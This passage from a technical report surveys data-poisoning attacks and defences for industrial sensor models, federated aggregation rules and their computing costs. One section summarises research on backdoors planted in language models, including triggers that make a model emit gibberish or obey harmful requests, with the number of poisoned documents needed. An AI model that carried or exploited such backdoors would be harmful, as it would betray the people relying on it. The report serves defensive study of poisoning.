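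The defender can partly control how much poisoned data an attack needs. Halving the alert threshold made several of the SWaT attacks harder and caused others to fail. Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors side by side, one that examined 2 time steps together and one that examined 22. For one attack on artificial signals, it took 8 poisoning samples to get past the first detector alone, 5 to get past the second alone, and 62 to get past both.

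### Fault detectors and controllers

Jean and Kuniyilh's power-grid backdoor worked when they altered 10% of the training samples, and became more effective when they altered 20%, 30% or 40%. They did not test smaller shares, which might also be enough. At the company with 40 sites, an attacker would need four gateways to supply 10% of the records.

Their attacker also trained the neural network that produced the trigger together with the fault detector, so the network could learn which small changes worked best. Someone with a few captured gateways might not be able to do this, because an attacker who can only send false readings would get no feedback from the detector. The data came from a simulation of a standard test grid.

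*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* presents an attack that needs less knowledge but far more control of the data. Engineers record a plant's inputs *u* and its internal quantities *x*, such as temperatures and concentrations, and compute a controller from the recording. The plant follows the rule

*x*(*k* + 1) = *A* *x*(*k*) + *B* *u*(*k*)

where *A* describes how the plant behaves by itself and *B* how it responds to the inputs. The attacker changes the recording so that *A* appears to be *A* + *δI*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which adds *δ* to the effect of each quantity on its own next value.

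The simplest case is a plant with one quantity, *x*, and with *A* = 0.5 and *B* = 1. With *δ* = −2, the plant seems to have *A* = −1.5. The engineers might then choose the input *u* = 1.5*x*, which should bring *x* to zero in one step because −1.5 + 1.5 = 0. In the real plant, *x* doubles at every step because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

This happens whichever controller the engineers choose. A stable controller must multiply any disturbance by a factor between −1 and 1 at each step. The factor in the real plant is the apparent factor minus *δ*, so if *δ* is at least 2 in absolute value, the real factor is always outside the stable range. With a smaller *δ*, some controllers the engineers might choose would still work. In plants with many quantities, the same argument applies to each eigenvalue of the controlled system.

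The attacker can calculate the false recording from the true one, without knowing *A*, *B* or how the engineers will compute the controller. But the attack changes every recorded value of *x* after the first, so it doesn't show that corrupting a small share of the data is enough. It suits an attacker who has gained access to the historian. In a simulated chemical reactor, the false values grew exponentially over the 15 recorded steps, so a simple check for impossible values might detect the attack in a longer recording.

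### A near-constant number of documents

Most of the results so far give the amount of malicious data as a share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share can be misleading. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. They trained the larger models on more text, as is usual, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

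The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to the training text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, and then produce gibberish. They measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of clean text and number of malicious documents.

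The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 malicious documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. In one test, they continued training a half-trained model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the malicious share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many malicious examples the model had been trained on. In another, they trained a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many malicious ones they needed.

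These are simple backdoors, and a more complicated behaviour might take more examples. Continued training on clean text gradually made the model that switched to German less likely to respond to the trigger. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that developers give a model before release.

### Whether the result applies to sensor data

Souly and colleagues did not test models trained on sensor data, but there is reason to expect similar results. Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them teaches the model little about how to respond to it. The same could be true of a fault detector if the trigger were a pattern that never appears in genuine readings, such as a small ripple in three signals at once.

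If 250 records were enough for such a backdoor, an attacker could supply them using three of the company's sensors. They would make up 0.25% of the 100,000 records. If the company expanded and collected a million records, the share would fall to 0.025%, but the backdoor might work just as well. The voice-command experiments described earlier give this some support, because a few dozen malicious recordings made a backdoor much more effective.

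If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, the best possible defence can tolerate more malicious records as the dataset grows. In the experiments on language models, the extra clean data did almost nothing to protect ordinary training with no defence.

In attacks without a trigger, however, the share of malicious records matters, because clean records offset their effect. Suppose an attacker wants a model to learn that the normal water level is lower than it is, and sends 250 records that are each 10 points too low. They lower the average by 2.5 points if there are 1,000 records in total, but by only 0.025 points if there are 100,000. The share probably also mattered when malicious reviews equal to 3% of the clean data nearly doubled the error on the IMDB film reviews.

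Model size may also matter. Larger language models can learn from fewer examples, which might make up for the larger amount of clean text. Models for sensor data are usually small and do not necessarily grow with the dataset. But model size cannot fully explain the result, because the number of malicious examples needed stayed about the same when Souly and colleagues increased only the clean data.

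Sensor readings are also noisy, so some honest readings may resemble the trigger and would train the model to respond correctly to it. This will happen more often as the amount of honest data grows. An attacker could use a more distinctive trigger, but a filter would then be more likely to catch it.

In any case, the figure of 250 documents should not be applied to sensor records, which may hold only a few numbers each. The malicious documents averaged about 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) each, or some 420,000 tokens in total.

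### Measurements that would settle the dispute

A company can measure part of its risk without waiting for an attack. It could list the software version, supplier, administrator account and network of every sensor and gateway, then work out the largest share of its records that a single flaw or stolen password would expose to tampering. If many companies published this figure, researchers would know how often a single flaw could let an attacker corrupt half the data.

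To estimate how likely this is, researchers would need reports of real break-ins that give the number of devices the attacker controlled, what those devices had in common, whether the attacker could change stored data, and how long the operator took to notice. They would need the full range of cases, because an average would hide the rare ones in which an attacker gains a majority.

The amount of malicious data an attacker needs is easier to study by experiment. Researchers could train the same fault detector on 10,000, 100,000 and a million honest records, adding 25, 250 or 2,500 malicious ones to each set. If success depends on the number of malicious records, 250 should work about equally well in all three sets. If it depends on their share of the data, 25 in the smallest set should work about as well as 2,500 in the largest. The experiment should include attacks with and without a trigger,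 because the answer may differ.

People who do not know which detector the test plant uses would then need to try the most promising attacks on it, with its controllers working. Continuing the trial through several rounds of retraining on clean data would also show whether an attacker can take over a sensor once and then give it up, or has to keep control of it until the real attack.

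## What detection costs, and which costs can be avoided

The most direct way to find out whether a record harms a model is to train the model with and without it. Nelson and colleagues based a defence for spam filters, called Reject on Negative Impact, on this idea. The defender tests both models on trusted data and discards the record if the model trained without it is more accurate.

The defender can test each record by retraining the model without it. This does not require knowing what the attack looks like, but every record requires another training run. If the company with 40 sites needs ten minutes to train a model on its 100,000 records, testing them all would take about 694 days, and the company would have to start again the next time it retrained. Paudice and colleagues consider the method impractical for many applications even if the defender tests only some of the records.

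This computation might also achieve little, because removing one record from 100,000 rarely changes a model's accuracy measurably. If an attacker has sent 250 similar records, removing one leaves 249 others that can do the same damage.

A faster version adds each record to a small trusted set instead. Baracaldo and colleagues compared their own method with this version, using sets of 20 records and ten repetitions. If training time is proportional to the number of records, this version would take the company about a day and a half. But a model trained on 20 records may respond to a new record very differently from a model trained on 100,000.

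### Testing whole groups of records

Baracaldo and colleagues' own method leaves out all the records from one source at a time. To test its 40 sites, the company would need 41 runs, one with all the records and one for each site left out. At ten minutes each, these runs would take 6 hours and 50 minutes. The researchers also used 20 trials of two runs each to measure how much accuracy normally changes. Doing the same would add 6 hours and 40 minutes.

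These runs are independent, so 81 computers could finish them all in ten minutes, which would save time but not energy.

Testing all 1,000 sensors separately would take nearly seven days, and a single sensor might have too little effect to measure. For such cases, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest choosing 10 to 20 groups at random, training on that selection with and without the group being tested, and repeating the test with other selections. With 20 sensors in each selection and five repetitions, the company could test every sensor in about 34 hours.

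Grouping works less well when the malicious records are a small share of a group or are spread across many groups. Suppose an attacker captures one of the 25 sensors at a site. A test of the whole site may miss the attack, because 96% of the site's records are honest. If the test detects it, the company discards 2,400 honest records along with the 100 malicious ones. The company could avoid this by testing the sensors one by one, which would take about four more hours. An attacker who captures one sensor at every site is harder to find, because leaving out any one site removes only a fortieth of the malicious records.

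Collusion also increases computing time, because the defender has to retest the remaining sources after finding each malicious one. The number of tests can then grow with the square of the number of sources. In the worst case, 40 sites would need 820 tests, which would take almost six days. The defender can often shorten the search by starting with sources whose records lie near the model's boundary between classes, since colluding sources have to place their records there.

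### Estimating a record's effect without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how the model would change if the defender left out a record and retrained. Paudice and colleagues describe using them against false labels. The defender ranks the records by estimated effect and asks a person to check the most harmful ones.

The estimate starts from a model trained on all *n* records. Leaving out record *i* changes the model's loss on trusted data by approximately

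*Δ*ᵢ ≈ (1/*n*) × *v*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient for record *i*, the direction in which that record moves the model's parameters, and *v* is the gradient for the trusted data. *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model, and so how far the parameters would move without the record. A negative *Δ*ᵢ means the model would do better without record *i*.

*H* has one entry for every pair of parameters, or ten billion entries for a model with 100,000 parameters. Programs therefore calculate *H*⁻¹*v* in small steps without writing out *H*. They do this once and then need only one gradient and one multiplication for each record. If the company's ten-minute training run consists of 50 passes through the data, one pass takes 12 seconds. Even if the estimate needed 500 passes, it would take 100 minutes instead of 694 days.

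The formula is accurate only for small changes to a model whose loss function curves smoothly, so it can be unreliable for large neural networks. It also underestimates the effect of records that work together. If the model already fits a malicious record well, *g*ᵢ is close to zero and so is the estimated effect. The filter Sever initially missed some malicious emails for the same reason.

### How the costs grow

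The table shows how much more computation each method needs when one quantity doubles and the others stay the same. It assumes that training time is proportional to the number of records multiplied by the size of the model.

| Method | Twice the records | Twice the sites or groups | Twice the model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without each record | 4 times | no change | 2 times |
| Retraining without each group | 2 times | 2 times, or up to 4 with repeated tests | 2 times |
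| Influence estimates | 2 times | no change | 2 times |
| Variance-based filter, per round | 2 times | no change | 2 times |
| Comparing every pair of updates | no change | 4 times | 2 times |
| Separate models that vote: training | 2 times | little change | 2 times |
| Separate models that vote: each prediction | no change | 2 times | 2 times |

Only retraining the model once for each record, with that record left out, takes four times as much computing when the number of records doubles. Variance-based filters, which look for a direction in which malicious records have a combined effect, and influence estimates both need a limited number of passes through the data. A data centre could run either on the company's records overnight.

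Krum, the basis of Multi-Krum, compares every pair of updates to find the one that most resembles the others. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) points out that this is hard to scale to many participants. Forty sites form only 780 pairs, which a server can compare almost instantly if the model is small, but 1,000 sensors form 499,500. Taking the median of each parameter separately avoids comparing pairs.

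### When and where the company pays

A gateway can be unable to run a computation that is trivial for a data centre. The time available also depends on how often the company retrains. It can easily spend seven hours testing its sites if it retrains once a month, but if it retrains every hour, it needs a faster method or many more computers.

Voting among separate models adds little computation to training, because each model learns from only part of the data. Most of the added computation comes at prediction time, when every model has to run. If one model takes a millisecond to run and 400 kilobytes of memory, 200 of them run in turn take 200 milliseconds and 80 megabytes. That is too slow for a controller that must respond within 100 milliseconds and too large for many small devices.

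Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, measured the energy that this kind of voting uses. They say researchers usually ignore how much computing a defence needs, or measure only the time it takes. On a desktop computer, Deep Partition Aggregation used over 200 watt-hours more with 500 models than with 15, which is more than ten typical phone batteries hold. This was an increase of just over 10% for 33 times as many models. The 500-model version was right about half the time, compared with about 80% for the 15-model version. The researchers did not compare either version with an undefended model, so the total energy the defence adds is unknown.

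They also warn that an attacker could work out which defence is running from its pattern of energy use. The attacker could then switch to an attack that the defence does not stop.

For devices that communicate by radio, sending data can take longer than computing. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) presents an encryption method that hides each participant's update from the server. The method protects privacy and does not detect poisoning, but the paper reports computation and communication separately. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, each participant's calculations took 0.43 seconds. Encryption made the message about 12 times larger, bringing it to 787 kilobytes. Sending that over a slow link of 50 kilobits per second would take about two minutes, compared with about ten seconds unencrypted.

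Communication can also grow faster than computation when there is no central server. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which devices must agree on which updates to use, so that malicious devices cannot send different versions to different neighbours. The system builds on a standard procedure in which every device sends its update to all the others, and each recipient then repeats and confirms it to everyone else. Four devices exchange about 100 messages in this stage, 13 exchange about 4,200, and 40 would exchange about 126,000.

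In tests of the system with 4 to 13 devices, reaching agreement took little time compared with training. To save time, the devices process messages from trusted senders first. Fast devices can also save power by waiting for slower ones before starting the exchange. The system tolerates malicious devices only if they make up less than a third of the total.

### Checking while the model trains

A defence can save computation by using gradients that the training already produces. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) did this in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* to defend against attacks that slightly alter about 1% of the training images to make the model misclassify one particular image. They found that about 8% of the altered images were responsible for the attack's success when they trained a model from scratch, and about 90% when they retrained only the last layer of an existing model.

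The images that matter must push the model in the same direction as the attacker's chosen image would if it had the false label. Their gradients therefore move away from those of their own class. They also start from different images and follow different paths, so each ends up with few close neighbours. The defence, called EPIC, uses this as follows:

1. Train normally for a while, such as 10 of 40 passes through the data.
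2. In each class, choose a small set of representative images whose gradients are close to those of as many others as possible.
3. Assign every image to its nearest representative.
4. Discard representatives that have no image assigned to them except themselves.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few passes.

The researchers compared gradients only at the model's last layer, which takes little more computation than calculating the loss. The table gives their results for 40 passes through the CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor.

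| Defence | Total time | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 min | 25% | 92.5% |
| EPIC, 10% of images as representatives | 22 min | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| EPIC, 30% of images as representatives | 17 min | 1.0% | 87.0% |
| Variance-based filter | 40 min | 17% | 90.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | 145 min | 21% | 91.9% |
| Training on simulated attacks | 122 min | 1% | 90.7% |
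| Limiting gradients and adding noise | 16 min | 2% | 70.3% |

EPIC adds little time because it discards images, which makes later passes shorter. Training on simulated attacks protected the model about as well but took more than five times as long. Adding noise was even faster than EPIC, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

EPIC is fast because it looks only for isolated gradients. Koh and colleagues' attacks on filters place malicious records close together, so EPIC might keep them. Yang and colleagues argue that it would take a great deal of computation to produce a group of slightly altered images whose gradients stay together throughout training. But an attacker who controls a gateway does not need to keep the alterations slight and can send many similar records.

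### Checking batches and sharing the work

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data complexity-based batch sanitization method against poison in distributed learning* that existing filters are too slow and laborious for real-time use. They train a detector in advance to recognize poisoned batches from measures of data complexity, which describe how hard the classes are to separate. False labels, for example, make the classes overlap more. Each site can then check its data in batches before local training.

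The possible saving is large if the malicious records are in the same batch. Suppose the company divides its 100,000 records into 100 batches of 1,000, and one batch is malicious. Checking every batch takes only 100 tests. If a batch contains just one malicious record, that record will hardly change how complex the batch looks, so the detector would probably not flag it. If the detector did flag the batch, repeatedly halving it would find the record in about 20 more tests. The detector also learns from examples of poisoning, and its designers expect to retrain it as new attacks appear.

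*Data poison detection schemes for distributed machine learning* (2020) describes a method in which a central server gives several machines overlapping training tasks, then checks their results against one another to find poisoned data. It also calculates how much overlap works best. In simulations, the method improved the final model's accuracy by up to 20% for a support vector machine, a type of classifier, and by up to 60% for logistic regression. When the server also did some of the training, allocating its computing power optimally reduced wasted resources by 20% to 100%. The overlap still adds work, doubling the total computation if, for example, two machines train on every record.

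### Comparing fewer or smaller things

In *Decentralized Learning Robust to Data Poisoning Attacks* (2022), Mao, Data and colleagues propose a rule for devices that train together without a server. Each device collects its neighbours' gradients and finds the two that are furthest apart. It removes whichever of the two has the greater total distance from all the others, and repeats this until it has removed about as many gradients as the attacker might control. It then averages the rest.

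Computation grows linearly with the number of model parameters, which makes the rule practical for larger models. The rule still compares every pair of neighbours, but a device with six neighbours has only 15 pairs.

The rule is guaranteed to work even if nearly half of a device's neighbours have poisoned data, as long as the poisoned devices still follow the rules of the exchange and the defender knows the largest share that could be poisoned. Honest gradients must also differ by no more than a limit *κ*. The error is then at most a multiple of *εκ*, where *ε* is the malicious share. At a share of 40%, this multiple exceeds 30, so the bound on the error is more than 12*κ*. Mao and colleagues proved these results mathematically but did not test the rule in experiments.

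A server can also compare a few models instead of many devices. In *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) train several small language models, each on updates from a random selection of devices, and look for a model that differs from the others. With five models, the server makes ten comparisons whether there are 40 devices or 1,000. It examines individual devices only after finding a suspicious model.

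They calculated how far apart two models will be after one round of training, on average:

average squared distance = (2*η*²/*n*) × [ *p*(1 − *p*)*b*² + *p* *V*ₘ + (1 − *p*)*V*ₕ ]

Here *n* is the number of updates used for each model, *η* is the training step size and *p* is the share of devices that are malicious. Malicious devices shift their updates by *b*, and *V*ₘ and *V*ₕ are the natural variances of malicious and honest updates. The shift increases the differences between the models because the random selections contain different numbers of malicious devices.

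The formula also shows that this method is faster but less sensitive when few sites are malicious. If one of the company's 40 sites is malicious, *p*(1 − *p*) is only 0.024. If the natural variances are equal, the attacker can then shift the malicious updates by more than six times the typical honest deviation before the average squared distance doubles. A server that examined each site's update separately might notice a much smaller shift.

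In simulations, Behfar and Mortier's method detected poisoning earlier and more reliably than the existing methods they tested. They ran all the simulated devices on one workstation with 256 gigabytes of memory, so the results do not show how well the training would work on real edge devices.

### Asking a language model

A general language model can check sensor data without training for the task. In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini motion readings from phones and watches, with labels such as "walking" or "sitting". They asked the models whether each label was false and, if so, what the correct one was.

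After seeing a few correctly labelled examples of each activity, all three models detected every false label and corrected it. But every label in the test was false, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "false" would also have had a perfect detection score.

GPT-4 took 12 to 25 seconds to answer, compared with about 0.01 seconds for a nearest-neighbour classifier running locally. That classifier corrected every label in two of the three datasets and 63% in the third. But choosing its settings and training it took up to three hours, and it needed about 41,000 correctly labelled samples of each activity.

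If the company split its records into 1,000 blocks of 100, GPT-4 would need three to seven hours to check them one after another. That is fast enough for a monthly check of stored data, but too slow for live data from 1,000 sensors that each take a reading every second, since they would fill ten blocks per second. Using GPT-4 would also mean sending the readings outside the company's network. Newer language models may be faster or more accurate, and a small one could perhaps run on site.

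### Measurements on small devices

Few researchers have measured how much computing it takes to detect poisoned data on the kind of hardware found in industrial plants. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* calls robust training on devices with limited resources an open challenge, because most methods were designed for powerful central servers. The best measurements on small devices are mostly for related tasks.

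*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) describes Sentinel, a defence that uses protected hardware on each device to record how the training program runs. The server checks the record and rejects the device's update if someone has changed the program's steps or important values. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Sentinel increased training time by 9% to 20% and memory use by less than 1%. A typical run on 256 images took 18.2 seconds instead of 15.2. The server needed less than 7 milliseconds to check each record.

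Sentinel blocked every backdoor in the tests, with a computing overhead that many devices could handle. Unlike most robust aggregation rules, it works even when honest sites have different data. But it checks how a device trains, so a device that correctly trains on false readings from a compromised sensor would pass. The training devices must also have suitable protected hardware, which old industrial equipment may lack.

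*DART* (2025) reports the time and energy used by several training methods on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. These methods make image models less sensitive to corrupted inputs but do not detect poisoning. Compared with ordinary training, they took 2 to 21 times as long per batch of images and used 2 to 6 times as much energy. The slowest method used only 6 times as much energy, so time is a poor substitute for measuring energy on a battery-powered device.

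Checking the inputs to a finished model can take much less computing. *AdvScan* (2026) detects manipulated inputs from changes in a chip's power consumption. On two microcontrollers, the tiny processors inside many sensors and appliances, it added about 2.6 milliseconds to each prediction. Very small devices can therefore run some security checks, but a check for poisoning usually has to compare many records or train a model, and a microcontroller may not have enough memory for either.

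### Whether speed requires stronger assumptions

The company can make some detection methods easier to run without weakening the defence. It can run the same tests on more computers, move them from a gateway to a data centre, or run them at night. A small fault detector might train in seconds instead of ten minutes, which would make even the slower methods possible. Better algorithms can also make a strong method feasible. Variance-based filters, for example, are a practical substitute for Tukey's median.

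Most of the other savings depend on an extra assumption about the attack. Testing by site is fast because it assumes that malicious records come from a few sites. EPIC assumes that malicious records have isolated gradients, and influence estimates assume that removing a record changes the model only slightly. An attacker who knows which method the company uses can try to violate its assumption. Slower methods are not necessarily safer, however. Reject on Negative Impact, for example, is weak when many malicious records do the same damage.

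For a company that can send all its data to a data centre, the amount of computation is probably not the main obstacle. Its gateways would only have to sign the readings and send them on, and the company could use several methods with different weaknesses. Computation is a bigger obstacle when the data must stay on the devices, when the model retrains continuously, or when the radio link is too slow to send everything. Companies in those situations may have to accept the stronger assumptions. A few calculations, such as trying every combination of sensors an attacker might have captured, are impractical even with more computers.

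### A benchmark that would settle the question

Published figures for the computation defences need are hard to compare because researchers use different models, attacks and computers. A useful benchmark would test every defence on the same sensor data with the same limit on computation, such as 1.1, 2 or 10 times that of an ordinary training run. It would measure how often attacks still succeed and how many unmanipulated records each defence discards, including records of rare faults.

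The tests should vary the attacks to check the assumptions behind each shortcut. The same number of malicious records could come from one site or from all 40, and the records could be nearly identical or very different. Each defence should also face an attacker who knows how it works. If the fast defences did as well as the slow ones throughout, computing cost would largely be an engineering problem. But if they did as well only when their assumptions held, using them would save computing time but weaken the company's protection.

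The tests should run on real devices as well as servers. *Demo* (Feng, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable starting point, a set of Raspberry Pi and Jetson Nano computers that train together while a monitor records their energy use. For industrial use, researchers would need to add microcontrollers and the programmable controllers that run plants. They should also report memory use, the amount of data sent, and both the average and the slowest response times, because a controller that is usually fast can still miss a deadline.

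## Telling unusual sites from malicious ones

Honest sites that are far apart can produce very different data, which makes malicious sites harder to detect. Suppose the company's 40 sites are electrical substations and one of them is in a desert. Its transformers run hot, so it reports 65 degrees while the others report about 50. An attacker who has captured a gateway at a cooler site might also report 65 degrees, and a filter that only compares temperatures would treat the two sites alike.

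An engineer with all the raw data could often tell an unusual site from a malicious one by checking the local weather and the load on each transformer. But the company may be unable to collect all the data in one place. Wei and Liu (2024), in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, point out that the participants in distributed AI systems often belong to different organizations, which may want to keep their data private. Some sites may also have network connections too slow to send all their data.

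### Training without pooling the data

In federated learning, the records stay at the sites. A typical round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to the sites.
2. Each site trains the model briefly on its own records.
3. Each site sends back an update, which lists the changes to the model's parameters.
4. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and applies the result to the model.

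The server repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. It never sees a temperature reading, only 40 lists of numbers per round.

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, including updates that it has coordinated with other attackers. A single such participant can control a plain average, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes, so robust aggregation uses a rule that limits this influence. The four best-known rules are:

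- **Coordinate-wise median:** for each parameter separately, take the middle value.
- **Trimmed mean:** for each parameter, discard the *f* highest and *f* lowest values and average the rest, where *f* is the number of malicious sites the server wants to tolerate.
- **Geometric median:** find the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- **Krum:** for each update, add up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of sites. Use the update with the smallest total.

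To see how these rules treat an unusual site, suppose seven sites each send a value for one parameter. Five ordinary sites send 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the desert site sends 12, so these six honest sites average 4. The seventh site is malicious, and the server allows for one malicious site.

| Rule | Result if the malicious site sends 60 | Result if it sends −7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 12 | 2.4 |
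| Median (either kind) | 3 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Krum | 2 | 2 |

All the robust rules limit the effect of the value of 60. When the malicious site sends −7, the trimmed mean discards that value and the desert site's 12, and averages the values from the five ordinary sites. This removes the desert site's influence along with the malicious site's.

### When robust rules ignore honest sites

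Robust rules can fail even when nobody is attacking. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which about half of the participants send +1 and the rest send −1. The average is close to 0, far from what any participant sent, but Krum and both kinds of median return +1 or −1, depending on which group is slightly larger.

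The researchers tested this with 20 honest participants and a set of handwritten digits in which some digits were much rarer than others. In a second test, 5 of 25 participants were malicious and used what the researchers call a mimic attack, in which all five copied the updates of one honest participant. This gave that participant's data too much weight. The table shows the models' accuracy when the participants' data was similar and when it differed.

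| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | Mimic attack, similar data | Mimic attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

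When participants held different data and none were malicious, models trained with Krum or the medians learned only the two or three most common digits. An industrial model might similarly learn normal operation and ignore rare faults.

A server cannot filter out the mimic attack by examining updates one at a time, because each malicious update is a copy of an honest one. Centred clipping did much better than the other robust rules. It starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each participant can pull the result from that guess, so it reduces the influence of unusual participants without ignoring them.

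An attacker can also exploit differences among honest participants without copying any of them. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* revisits older attacks designed for settings where participants have similar data. Adjusting these attacks for how widely the honest updates varied made them much more effective, and they often did more damage than attacks designed for differing data.

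### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing to make honest updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups called buckets, averages each bucket, and applies the rule to the averages.

With buckets of *s* updates, the expected squared difference between two honest averages is at most 1/*s* of the limit for single updates. The reshuffling also makes it less likely that the server will ignore the same site in every round. But one malicious site spoils its whole bucket. If 4 of the company's 40 sites are malicious, buckets of two give 20 averages, of which up to 4, or 20%, are bad. Buckets of five give only 8 averages, of which up to 4, or half, are bad.

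Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object that bucketing depends too much on luck, because a bad shuffle can give the server a poor result. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is not random. The server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule.

In the example with seven sites, each value becomes the average of its six closest values. If the malicious site sends 60, all six honest values become 4 and the malicious one becomes 13.8. The median is then 4, exactly the average of the original honest values.

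Mixing does not help if the malicious site sends −7. Most of the ordinary sites' values are closer to −7 than to the desert site's 12, so mixing leaves out the desert site more often than the malicious one. Four of the seven mixed values are 0.8 and three are 4, so the median is 0.8, which is further from the honest average than the 2 the server would get without mixing.

Such failures are compatible with the method's guarantee, which limits the error in proportion to how much honest updates vary. Allouah and colleagues describe a rule by its robustness coefficient *κ*, defined by

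(error of the combined update)² ≤ *κ* × (variance of the honest updates)

For Krum and both kinds of median, the proven value of *κ* does not approach zero even when very few sites are malicious. With mixing, it is roughly proportional to the malicious share of sites, and no rule can do better by more than a constant factor. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, mixing did significantly better than earlier methods.

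Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, look for updates that are suspiciously similar as well as those that are suspiciously different. Their server gives each participant two scores. The first is high if the participant's update is fairly close to many others, and the second is low if the update is almost identical to its nearest neighbours, which may indicate collusion. The server multiplies the scores, excludes the participants with the lowest results and takes a weighted average of the remaining updates. The researchers report that this works when participants have very different data and other defences fail.

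However, an attacker might be able to use the second score to get an honest site excluded. Suppose the server allows for five malicious sites, and all five copy the desert site exactly. The copies and the original would then have a similarity score of zero, and the server would exclude all six.

### How differences lower the breakdown point

Better rules can solve only part of the problem. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that when honest sites differ, every method can fail even if fewer than half of the sites are malicious.

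They measure the differences using gradients. Here ∇*L*ᵢ is the gradient of site *i*'s loss, which describes how changing the model's parameters would affect the fit to that site's data, and ∇*L* is the average gradient of the honest sites. The limits *G* and *B* must satisfy the following condition for every possible model:

average of ‖∇*L*ᵢ − ∇*L*‖² over honest sites ≤ *G*² + *B*² ‖∇*L*‖²

*G* covers the differences that remain when the model fits the honest sites as well as possible overall and ∇*L* is zero, while *B* covers differences that grow as the model moves away from that point. Earlier theory used only *G*, which excluded even simple regression problems. For example, if one site's gradient is *θ* and another's is always 0, their variance is *θ*²/4, which has no upper limit. Their average gradient is *θ*/2, so setting *B*² = 1 is enough.

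The theorem states that a method can guarantee a limited error only if

*f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²)

Even then, the error *ε* in the worst case is at least

*ε* ≥ (1/(8*μ*)) × *f* *G*² / (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*)

Here *ε* is the model's loss on the honest sites minus the lowest possible loss, and *μ* describes how sharply the loss function curves. The table shows how the fraction *f*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*) grows for the company's 40 sites.

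| Malicious sites | *B*² = 0 | *B*² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | no limit |

With *B*² = 2, the company can tolerate fewer than 10 malicious sites, compared with fewer than 20 when *B* is zero. Going from 4 malicious sites to 8 also multiplies the minimum error by six, rather than by less than three.

The proof describes two situations that the server cannot tell apart, as in the earlier tie between two groups of 20 sites. Suppose one parameter of a fault detector matters only for old cooling pumps. Of the 20 sites with old pumps, ten have data that favours a high value and ten have data that favours a low one. The other 20 sites have modern pumps, so their data has almost no effect on this parameter.

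Suppose 40 sites send updates to a server. Ten favour a low value, ten favour a high value, and the other 20 have no relevant data. One group of ten is malicious, but the server receives the same 40 updates whichever group it is, so its answer is wrong in at least one of the two cases. Although 30 sites are honest, only ten of them have relevant data, so the attacker only has to match those ten.

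This example also shows where *B*² = 2 comes from. Suppose the model is far from suiting the honest sites, so that the ten honest sites with old pumps each have a gradient of 3 while the 20 modern sites have gradients close to 0. The average gradient is then 1, and the average squared difference from it is

(10 × 2² + 20 × 1²) / 30 = 2

The limit therefore depends on how many honest sites have data about the same thing. If only one honest site had relevant data, a single malicious site could create a tie. The theorem covers the worst case, so a company whose sites differ this much will not necessarily suffer such an error. A few verified readings from old pumps could break the tie.

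### Training with one digit per site

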